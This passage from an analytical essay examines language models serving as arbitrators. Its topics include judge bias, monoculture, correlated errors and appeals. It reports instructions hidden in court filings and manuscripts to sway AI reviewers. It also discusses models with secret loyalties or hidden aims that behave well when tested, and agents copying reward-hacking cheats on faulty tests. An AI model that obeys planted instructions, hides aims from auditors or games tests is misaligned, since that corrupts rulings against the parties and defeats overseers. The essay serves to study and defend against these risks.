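Removing the style seems to work better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model's selections followed a recognizable pattern, but none of the wording was its own. When the models judged one another's selections without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

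An institution could copy this by having software restate both briefs in the same plain style before the judge reads them. The American Arbitration Association's tool already summarizes each side's submissions and lets the parties check the result. But restating an argument can weaken it, and in law the exact words often matter, so the café owner's email has to reach the judge unchanged. The software would probably be a language model too, and it might restate the joiner's brief better because that brief is easier for it to process.

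It would be better to tell the opposing party and the institution's staff which model drafted a brief, and to remove this information from the judge's copy. Chae and colleagues also told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, with an average of about 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those labeled as another model's. The true author made almost no difference. If a rule required every brief to name the model that drafted it on the first page, that statement could therefore bias the ruling.

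Instructions reduce bias in some judges more than in others. When Xu and colleagues told the models not to consider whether a human or an AI had written a résumé, Llama 3.3's bias fell from 79 to 30 points, but DeepSeek-V3's fell only from 72 to 60. Yang and colleagues had judges compare texts separately on accuracy, logic and three other qualities, and then take the majority result. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in the models that had shown it strongly. Having the judge reason at length before deciding is less dependable. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced undeserved self-preference, but the results were mixed when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, and some Qwen models became more biased.

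An institution could easily combine these measures, but how much each one reduces the bias depends on the model, so it would still need the rewriting test to find out how much bias was left. If the rewritten briefs kept winning, it should send cases with one self-represented party to a human arbitrator.

### When the provider has a stake in the case

Suppose a building firm refuses to pay its bill for using Claude, and its contract with Anthropic sends disputes to arbitration. If the arbitration institution also uses Claude as its judge, Anthropic has supplied the judge in its own case. Anthropic has money at stake, even though the model does not. A similar conflict would arise if a patent office used Gemini to examine applications from Google or one of its competitors.

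None of the experiments above tested whether a model favours its provider when the provider is a party. A simple test would be to give the model the same file twice, changing only whether the party is the provider or a rival. This might well reveal no bias, since a company has good commercial reasons to avoid an obvious one. But passing the test wouldn't satisfy the rule applied to Lord Cottenham, because a firm that lost to Anthropic would still have to trust a product that its opponent can alter.

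Less direct interests are harder to handle. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the US Supreme Court overturned an award because one of the arbitrators hadn't disclosed that a party had paid him about $12,000 over several years for engineering advice. Nobody accused him of actual bias. A model provider may earn millions of dollars a year from a large builder that appears before its model, while the joiner pays $20 a month. If a court treated the provider like an arbitrator, the institution would have to disclose the builder's contract. Providers would probably object to publishing their customer lists, but they could check the parties' names privately before each case.

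The provider also gains if lawyers believe that its judge favors text from the provider's own drafting tool, because every firm with cases before that judge would then have a reason to buy the tool. The provider needn't intend this or even know that the bias exists, but it would have little incentive to look for it, so someone else should run the tests for self-preference.

A human judge with a conflict of interest steps aside, or recuses herself, and a colleague takes the case. Recusing a model should be easier, since an institution can switch to another provider's model in minutes. American judges usually decide for themselves whether they have to step aside, but an institution shouldn't leave that decision to the model. Before any dispute arises, it needs to adopt a written rule that excludes a model whenever its provider is a party, owns part of a party or has a substantial financial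 interest in the result.

The rule may also exclude models made by companies in which a party has invested. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. In a dispute with Google, replacing Gemini with Claude would therefore still mean using a model from a company in which Google has a financial interest. An institution could run an open model on its own machines to prevent the developer from changing or monitoring it during the case, but this wouldn't remove any bias from the original training.

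Some cases would affect every AI provider, such as a ruling on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books, or an election between candidates who disagree about regulating AI. No commercial model could meet a strict recusal rule in these cases. American courts have a rule of necessity, which lets judges hear a case about their own salaries because every other judge has the same interest. That rule wouldn't justify using a model here, because a human judge could hear the case.

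## One model deciding every case

An arbitrator who misreads polite complaints may wrongly rule against one customer, but the next customer will probably have a different arbitrator. If an institution replaced all its arbitrators with copies of one model that had the same flaw, both customers would lose for the same reason. The copies might be right as often as the people they replaced, but they would repeat the same mistakes in similar cases, and anyone who learned to sway or alter one copy could do the same to all of them.

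### The same average with larger swings

Suppose an institution decides 10,000 disputes a year and gets 5% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one case makes a mistake in another no more likely, it will make 500 mistakes in an average year. The standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22

In about 19 years out of 20, the total will therefore fall between roughly 456 and 544.

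Now suppose that one model decides all 10,000 disputes. It has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes it decide every case wrongly, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. The average is still 500, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000, and the standard deviation is

10,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2,180

No real model would be this extreme, but errors don't have to move together very much to make a difference. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two cases, the standard deviation is

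√(475 × (1 + 9,999ρ))

The spread in the number of errors is 22 if they are uncorrelated and 2,180 if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 219, ten times the uncorrelated figure. Human arbitrators also share training and habits, so their errors aren't fully independent either.

A more realistic flaw would affect one kind of case. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 disputes depend on a politely worded complaint like the café owner's, and the model wrongly decides in all 500 that the customer never complained. The error rate is still 5%, but every mistake now harms a customer who complained politely. Human arbitrators would have ruled for many of those customers.

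One advantage of a single model is that one repair fixes every copy. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that discrimination may also be easier to find when every result comes from the same algorithm. But a repair helps only future parties. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a losing party has three months to ask a court to annul an award, and a misread email isn't one of the permitted grounds. The 500 polite customers would probably have no remedy even if the institution admitted the flaw.

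### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants only one crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Most of their work is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

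"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that, under certain conditions, two competing firms can each be better off choosing the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, but make worse hires on average than if both had used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the runner-up from a ranking that may be wrong. Its own evaluators would have given it a second opinion on the remaining candidates.

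*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies this result to courts and warns of a decline in quality too gradual to notice, made worse by bad precedents. But the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model arises because two firms choose from the same pool, and two arbitrators deciding separate invoices don't share a pool. If a model is more accurate than each arbitrator, it makes fewer mistakes in total, although the mistakes may be more alike. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in markets like the one it models.

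A shared algorithm could also shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however many algorithms the firms use. This works for hiring but not for adjudication, where the number of claims that can succeed isn't fixed. An arbitrator or a patent examiner applies a standard, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that when every decider uses a fixed pass mark, a person has a better chance of passing somewhere if the deciders use different algorithms. A claim that deserves to fail should fail everywhere, but if the model wrongly rejects the kind of claim a builder usually brings, he would lose every time he brought one.

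Language models already agree a good deal about whom to reject. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested how ten open models chose between pairs of job applicants before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training raised the rate of systemic exclusion, in which models consistently reject the same person, from 5.6% to 17.3%. Afterwards the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because the models had become less likely to pick older applicants. They had also become better at picking qualified applicants, so some of the extra agreement was an improvement. Copies of a single model would agree even more than these ten different models did.

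Hedden and Raghavan find most of the objections to monoculture weak, but they take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm may stop people from learning. In their simulation, people choose in turn between two options, and each picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, people may never try it again. When people are in separate groups that don't share results, they are more likely to discover which option is better.

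Courts learn in a similar way. American appeals courts often disagree about what a statute means, and the Supreme Court may wait to see how the competing readings work before it chooses one. If all the courts used the same model, they would probably adopt the same reading from the start. The model could write a good argument for the other reading, but nobody would find out how that reading worked in practice.

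### Rehearsing a case

A party with access to the judge model can have it decide ten drafts of a brief in private, then file the draft that won. Lawyers have long tailored their briefs to human judges, but they can't test drafts on them this way.

Suppose the joiner has a weak case, and the judge model would rule for him on only 16% of the briefs that his lawyer might write. She writes ten. If each has an independent 16% chance, the probability that at least one wins is

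1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.825

so rehearsal raises his chance from 16% to about 82%.

In practice the gain would usually be smaller. Ten briefs about the same email have a lot in common, and if the contract clearly favours the café owner, all ten should lose. The lawyer also has to guess what the owner will argue. And a draft may win in rehearsal only because the model gives different answers on different runs, and then it's no more likely than the others to win when she files it. She can check for this by running the draft several more times. An institution that makes its model's output repeatable, which is otherwise a good idea, also makes rehearsal more reliable.

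There is some evidence that rehearsal works on models that review scientific papers. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) repeatedly redrafted papers in response to AI reviews and raised their scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 without changing the science. Presentation can influence a paper's overall score more than a decision about whether an email reported a defect, so the effect on arbitration could be smaller.

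Some of the gain from rehearsal would also be fair. A lawyer who learns that her first draft buried her best argument should move it to the front. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* notes that judges must be open to persuasion but not too easily persuaded. Rehearsal becomes unfair when the winning draft contains no better argument and just happens to suit the model.

Companies already sell tools that do something similar. Thomson Reuters sells *Quick Check Judicial*, which compares the authorities cited in both sides' briefs, and promises lawyers "the same analysis your judge will see". The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator goes further by predicting the decision. The American Arbitration Association (2026) said in its announcement that the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as its AI arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human to sign. The two products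 may still use different versions of the model or different instructions.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page, one party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, corrects the model's summaries, and receives a simulated decision with reasons. No human arbitrator takes part, and the result is not binding. The association's suggested uses include "testing strategies". It announced the simulator in March, but the product page gives August as the launch date and says the simulator will cover both commercial and construction disputes.

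If the association lets a party run the same dispute through the simulator many times, the party could use it much as the joiner's lawyer did. For now, winning in the simulator would at most get the party a favourable draft award, because a human arbitrator still has to approve it. If the model's ruling were final, a party that won in the simulator would probably win the case too.

Predictable rulings also have the large benefit of helping people settle. Suppose the joiner thinks he has an 80% chance of winning his $4,800, the café owner thinks he has a 40% chance, and arbitration would cost each of them $500. He expects to win $3,840 less his costs, so he won't accept less than $3,340. She expects to lose $1,920 plus her costs, so she won't pay more than $2,420, and they can't agree. If a simulator convinces both that his chance is 70%, he should accept anything above $2,860 and she should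 be willing to pay up to $3,860. They can settle anywhere between those amounts and save a combined $1,000 in arbitration costs.

This works only if both sides believe the same forecast. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* warns that a simulator used by one party may reinforce that party's version of the dispute, and that a richer party could use the result to push its opponent into a bad settlement. It contrasts the simulator with a service from Stockholm's arbitration institute, in which both parties agree to take part and a human expert gives a non-binding assessment within 21 days. The American association could similarly run one simulation on both sides' real submissions and show both the result. That would keep most of the benefit for settlement without letting either side rehearse privately on the association's simulator, though a party could still practise on a similar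 model elsewhere.

### Instructions planted in filings

A party can also try to influence a model with text that isn't an argument. In July 2025, Lin identified 18 scientific papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). One author defended the practice as a test for reviewers who secretly relied on AI. Lin rejects this defence because a test wouldn't need to favour the author, as all of these instructions did.

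A similar case reached a Connecticut court in the summer of 2026. Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company without a lawyer, hid instructions in his filings that told any AI system to agree with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a person at the court noticed the pages looked odd, and that the court wasn't using AI to process documents. Elliott called the hidden text an "audit" of the court's systems. Judge Walter Spader sanctioned him on 6 August. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind in the United States.

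Spader praised AI as a help to people who can't afford a lawyer, but he objected to the secrecy. He wrote that anything meant to influence a decision has to be "said openly, on the record, where the other side may hear it". This is very close to Fuller's view of adjudication, since a party can't answer an argument she doesn't know exists.

A labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers over a command hidden in a petition to manipulate the court's AI, Marques reports in *Prompt injection*. The court uses Galileo, a tool that helps draft rulings in all of Brazil's labour courts. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court's AI flagged the text and that the fine was $16,000. According to an account on the website of OAB-MT, a Brazilian bar association, the employer never responded to the claim, so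 there was no opposing lawyer to notice the command.

The safeguard worked in this case. But all the labour courts share one tool, so an instruction that got past the safeguard in Parauapebas could have worked in every court. An update that blocked the instruction would also protect every court, so the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders find the weakness first.

The courts of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais have issued guidance on commands hidden in documents, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). It tells judges never to let a model weigh evidence or decide the merits, partly because a hidden command can do less harm if the model has less to decide. It also suggests filtering documents before the model processes them and having a second model check the first one's output. An institution that made a model the final arbiter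 would give up the strongest of these protections, the limit on what the model decides, and would have to rely on the other two.

### Control of the judge

The people who supply and run a model can replace it or rewrite its instructions without telling the parties, so they don't need to hide anything in a filing to influence its decisions. In Guo's experiment with conference papers, the later version of Claude Opus was far stricter than the earlier one, so replacing the model can matter a lot.

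In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation, and began publishing its prompts. Users noticed the change at once because the answers were absurd. They would have been much less likely to notice a change that made an arbitrator model rule slightly less often that customers had reported a defect.

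A few altered rulings would be harder still to find. If someone made the model wrongly decide ten chosen cases out of 10,000, the number of mistakes might rise from 500 to 510. The total varies by about 22 through chance alone, so the institution's statistics would look normal.

Human officials can refuse improper orders. In January 2021, President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state to "find 11,780 votes", and the secretary refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone trying to seize power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. It warns about both AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader and those with "secret loyalties", which someone has trained to serve their interests while appearing to behave normally.

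Election certification illustrates the concern about one model deciding every case. Thousands of county officials now take part, and anyone who wanted to block or change a national result would have to win over many of them. If every county used the same model, controlling that model would be enough. A model secretly loyal to its owner could handle every local race correctly for years and then favour its owner in one presidential election.

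Paper ballots would limit the damage a secretly loyal model could do, since an audit could still expose a false count. But the audit wouldn't show whether the model had ruled honestly on 3,000 ballots with illegible postmarks. This scenario is speculative, and there seems to be no public evidence that any commercial model has a secret loyalty. However, a state that let a model decide elections would give people a much stronger reason to create one that does.

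Training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, so a model's aims can differ from its instructions without anyone intending it. If an institution trained its model on whether arbitrators signed its drafts, the model might learn to write drafts that busy people sign, whether or not they are correct. More seriously, a model might pursue some other aim and behave well whenever it detects a test, so measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

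Interpretability researchers try to detect such aims by examining the computations inside a model. Their tools have become useful but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence against a dishonest judge. An institution that rents its model would also usually have to rely on the provider to run the tools and report the results.

### Fixed versions, published prompts and outside audits

An institution can prevent unannounced changes by keeping a fixed copy of the model and its instructions. Before hearing any cases, it could publish a digital fingerprint of both, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. An auditor could later check the fingerprint, rerun a case file and see whether the model gave the same ruling. Arbitration files are confidential, so the auditor would have to promise secrecy, but she could still check a random sample.

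This would show that the right model had made the ruling, but a model that had a secret loyalty from the start would pass the same check. A fixed version also keeps its flaws until the institution replaces it. The institution could announce replacements in advance and apply them only to disputes that arise later, so that nobody changes the judge in the middle of a case.

Publishing the instructions lets people object to them. An applicant would want to know if a patent office had told its model to resolve doubts in favour of rejection. But publication would also let a party with a copy of the model rehearse his case as often as he liked on the same system that would decide it.

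For a single disputed election, the authorities could publish the fingerprint beforehand and the instructions after the ruling. That won't work for an arbitration institution, because its instructions would be public after the first case, with thousands more to decide. It should probably publish them anyway, because companies with hundreds of past awards can work out much of what the instructions contain, which gives them an advantage over the café owner.

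Outside auditors can look for hidden aims if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. An arbitration institution that rents a model has much the same access as the fourth team, so it would need a contract that gives independent auditors the access the other three had. Even then, a carefully concealed loyalty might be harder to find than one planted for an exercise.

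Auditors can also test a model's rulings, for example by swapping the party names in a thousand old election disputes and checking whether the rulings change. This would catch a general preference for one party, but it could miss a model that someone had trained to favor one side only in a particular race.

For small invoice disputes, a fixed model version, published instructions and regular audits may be enough, because few people would bother to corrupt a model to win $4,800. A presidency is worth far more to an attacker, who would need only one rigged ruling. Current audits can't rule out that someone has corrupted a model to favor them in a single case.

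## Appeal and second opinions

The case for a model as final arbiter depends on people being able to find and correct its mistakes. Audits can measure mistakes across thousands of rulings, but a party who has lost wants someone to look at her own case. Courts offer this through appeal, in which a second decider reviews the ruling. A second model could do the same cheaply and in minutes. Whether this would help depends on what the appeal is for and how often the two models make the same mistakes.

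### What appeals are for

Suppose a model rules that the café owner's email didn't report a defect, and she appeals. She wants the second decider to correct a mistake, but appeals have other purposes too. If lower courts have read vague complaints differently, a higher court can settle the law. The loser also gets another hearing, in which she can answer the ruling as well as her opponent. And a judge who expects a higher court to read her ruling has a reason to take care over it.

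A model could help correct errors, and it could give the owner a hearing by answering each of her objections. But if the model on appeal is a copy of the one that ruled against her, she might reasonably feel that nobody new has listened.

Someone with public authority should choose between readings of the law, even if a model could choose one and explain it well, because the choice would bind people who took no part in the case. If every lower court used the same model, a higher court would also rarely see the disagreements that show which questions need settling.

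Discipline through appeal works least well on a model. A human judge who dislikes being reversed may write her next ruling more carefully, but a model with fixed weights will make the same mistake again. Reversals can still put pressure on the institution that runs the model, if someone counts them and has the power to demand that the model be fixed.

### When two models make the same mistake

Two models have correlated errors if they tend to go wrong in the same cases. Suppose an institution has two models decide every yes-or-no case, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Their ruling stands if they agree, and a human decides if they don't. When both models are wrong, they give the same answer, so the wrong ruling stands without human review.

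If two models each get 10% of cases wrong and a human decides the cases where they disagree, the human's workload depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. With independent errors, both models are wrong in 1% of cases, and 18% reach the human. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong in 6% of cases, and only 8% reach the human.

| | Independent errors | Second model repeats 60% of the first's errors |
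|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Only the first wrong | 9% | 4% |
| Only the second wrong | 9% | 4% |
| Both wrong, unnoticed | 1% | 6% |

Even the second pair is better than a single model, whose mistakes would all stand. But the institution could easily think the second pair is more reliable than the first, because it disagrees less than half as often and makes less work for the human, when it actually lets through six times as many mistakes. The human will also make mistakes. If she gets a tenth of her cases wrong, the total error rates rise to 2.8% for the first pair and 6.8% for the second.

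Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this overlap. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share of cases that both models get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each err in 10% of cases, the probability that both err on the same case is 1% plus 9% times ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both err in 6% of cases, the correlation is about 0.56.

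Real models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. (The 60% in the example is a different quantity, the chance that the second model is wrong when the first one is.) Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

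Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Judge models also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A model hearing an appeal might therefore uphold a wrong ruling because it would have made the same mistake.

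Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims and inferred from the models' internal activity which claims they accepted. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

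The formula helps explain this. If two models each have a 10% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces unnoticed mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3% of cases. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce unnoticed mistakes to 2.0%. An institution should therefore not accept a much less accurate reviewer just because it comes from another company.

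The correlation between models' errors depends heavily on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of Claude and Gemini were almost unrelated across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

None of these studies used legal disputes. The closest evidence comes from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study of split federal appeals, where the models agreed with one another much more often than with the court. The models were clearly departing from the court together, though disagreeing with a divided court isn't necessarily a mistake.

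### Why a second ruling isn't automatically better

Suppose the losing party appeals every case and the second model's ruling replaces the first. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, the error rate stays at 10%. If their errors are independent, the appeal corrects the ruling in 9% of cases and makes it wrong in another 9%. If the models share 60% of their mistakes, both figures fall to 4%.

Appeals can reduce errors if people who wrongly lost are more likely to appeal. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Half of the people who wrongly lost appeal, but only a tenth of those who rightly lost, which makes 50 + 90 = 140 appeals. A second model with the same 10% error rate but independent errors corrects 45 of the 50 wrong rulings and wrongly overturns 9 of the 90 right ones, reducing wrong rulings from 100 to 64. If the second model has the same error rate but repeats 60%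 of the first model's mistakes, it corrects 20 rulings and wrongly overturns about 4, leaving 84 wrong.

New arguments can help too. The café owner may not have realized that her case depended on the word "defect" until she read the ruling. On appeal, she could explain that the joiner had promised on the phone to fix the shelf. Many appeal courts refuse new evidence, partly to make people present their whole case the first time. That rule is harsh on someone without a lawyer, and an appeal from a model's ruling could allow more new evidence because rereading the file costs little.

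The second decision-maker can also be better informed than the first. Human appeal courts often have several judges and more time for each case. A second model has such an advantage only if it is more accurate, has better sources or gets help from a person.

### In re Mitchell

Brian Mitchell, a patent attorney in San Francisco, relied on a second model and got into serious trouble. In 2025 he was representing Magpul Industries, which makes firearm accessories, in a lawsuit over patents on ammunition magazines. He submitted a chart proposing how the court should read ten terms, with 48 citations to the patents and the records of their examination. Only two of the citations were real, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*.

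Mitchell told the judge that he had uploaded the documents and asked an AI tool for supporting quotations. He then asked it to confirm that they were verbatim and to check its work again, and it said it had done so. He gave the results to a different AI tool, which "did not catch these errors. Rather, it compounded the problem." Magpul brought in other lawyers. Nikolaidis (2026) reports in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* that the US patent office posted an order in August 2026 publicly reprimanding Mitchell.

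One case can't show how often a second model fails, because the cases where it catches the mistake don't make the news. It's also unclear whether the second tool had the patent documents. Mitchell said only that he gave it the results, and without the documents it could judge only whether a quotation looked plausible. A model that reviews a ruling likewise needs the whole record as well as the ruling. An ordinary text search would have checked the quotations better than any model.

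### Panels of models

A panel seems safer than a single reviewer, but correlated errors make it smaller than it looks. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of short texts were related, for example whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

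Kohli's panel was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on one set of texts, and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. On the first set, when all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine judges who made their mistakes independently would almost never all be wrong on the same text. But an answer counted as right if it matched that of most of the 100 people who had read the same text. Some of the texts were ambiguous, so some of the models' shared mistakes may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. A panel ruling on the café owner's email could run into the same problem.

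Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges built from a smaller number of models checked labels on products for sale online. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members. A panel also protects an institution from relying on a bad model when it doesn't know in advance which one is best for its cases.

Voting among models can't correct an error that all of them make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%. Chen also found that, on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely worked better than using the best single one.

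Human judges on a panel usually discuss a case before they rule. Two studies from November 2026 give reasons to be cautious about letting models do the same. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of a manager and eight programmers.

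With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. When the same model built software to recommend news articles, the gap was only 3 points. On the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix problems they had noticed. Statistically, these lapses accounted for most of the gap. Reviewing one another's work or talking in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work.

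A panel of judge models could fail if each member relied on another to check the deadline or read the original email. The institution could assign one member to check the record using a written checklist.

The other study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. When the shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats cheated anyway. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time.

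For judges, cheating might mean taking a shortcut such as ruling from a summary without opening the documents. Vaid's results suggest that reversing such a ruling wouldn't be enough if other models could still read it and copy the method. The institution should at least keep reversed rulings out of the material it gives its judges.

Neither study involved legal rulings. Discussion can also help. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. A panel member might similarly point out a phone call that the others had overlooked. The models could therefore write their rulings independently, then exchange reasons and vote again. If the institution kept both sets of votes, it could check whether members changed their minds because of evidence or just followed the majority.

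### Choosing a route of appeal

The simplest appeal is to run the same model again. If the rulings differ, the institution can send the case to a human. But rerunning the model won't catch a mistake it makes every time. If every copy rejects complaints that don't contain the word "defect", the café owner would lose every appeal.

A different model is more likely to notice an error than the model that made it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models.

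Song also describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them. A second model should therefore decide the case before it reads the first ruling.

Only a human is likely to catch many of the mistakes that models share, and human time costs money. Suppose a human review costs the café owner $500, and all she knows is that the model gets 10% of cases wrong. A perfect reviewer would have a 10% chance of saving her $4,800, which is worth $480 on average, so the review isn't worth the fee. If the institution refunds the fee when she wins, she pays it only 90% of the time, or $450 on average, and the review becomes just worthwhile for her, though still not for a customer with a $200 claim.

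The institution could instead pay for a human review whenever two models disagree, and spread the cost over all its cases. At $500 a review and an 8% disagreement rate, this would add $40 to each case. These reviews would be automatic, so nobody would need to know that they could appeal, or how. When the models agreed, the loser could still request a human review for a refundable fee, which the institution would waive for people who couldn't afford it. It could also require a large builder to deposit the disputed sum before appealing, to stop him from using appeals just to delay payment.

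Reviewing decisions even when nobody appeals matters because many people with a right to appeal don't use it. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often with no human involved. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. People had 30 days to appeal, but many never saw the notice because it had gone to an online account they no longer used.

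Health insurance is only a rough comparison, because people as well as software make the decisions. According to KFF, a health policy research group, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve treatment in 2023. The insurers at least partly reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, but many people who didn't appeal would probably have won.

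These figures suggest that a right to request a human would do little for people without lawyers if it depended on a notice and a deadline. The notice should state in plain language what the model decided and why, and the person should be able to request a human by replying to it. Institutions should also publish how many people request a human and how many of them win. A low appeal rate could mean people accept the rulings, or that they don't know they can challenge them.

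As with wrongly granted patents, some mistakes will come to light only if humans decide a random sample of cases. They should do so without seeing the models' rulings, and the sample should include cases in which the models agreed. In the example with two models, 300 cases in which the models agreed would contain about 4 mistakes if the errors were independent, and about 20 if the second model repeated 60% of the first model's errors. The sample would correct very few rulings, but the institution could use it to estimate how far to trust the models' agreement.

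## Who answers for the decision

A café owner who has wrongly lost $4,800 may want somebody to answer for the ruling, even if an appeal corrects it. Answering for a decision requires giving the real reasons for it, being open to challenge, bearing the consequences if it is bad, and having the lawful power to make it. When a model decides, these requirements could fall on the model, the company that provides it, the institution that uses it or the person who signs, and a party can easily meet one without meeting the others. For example, an institution could compensate the café owner without knowing why she lost, and an arbitrator could sign lawfully without having read her email.

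### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which seems reasonable to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model rules against the café owner because her brief is angry, but gives as its reason that her email never mentioned a defect. She will then waste her appeal arguing about the email, which did not decide the case.

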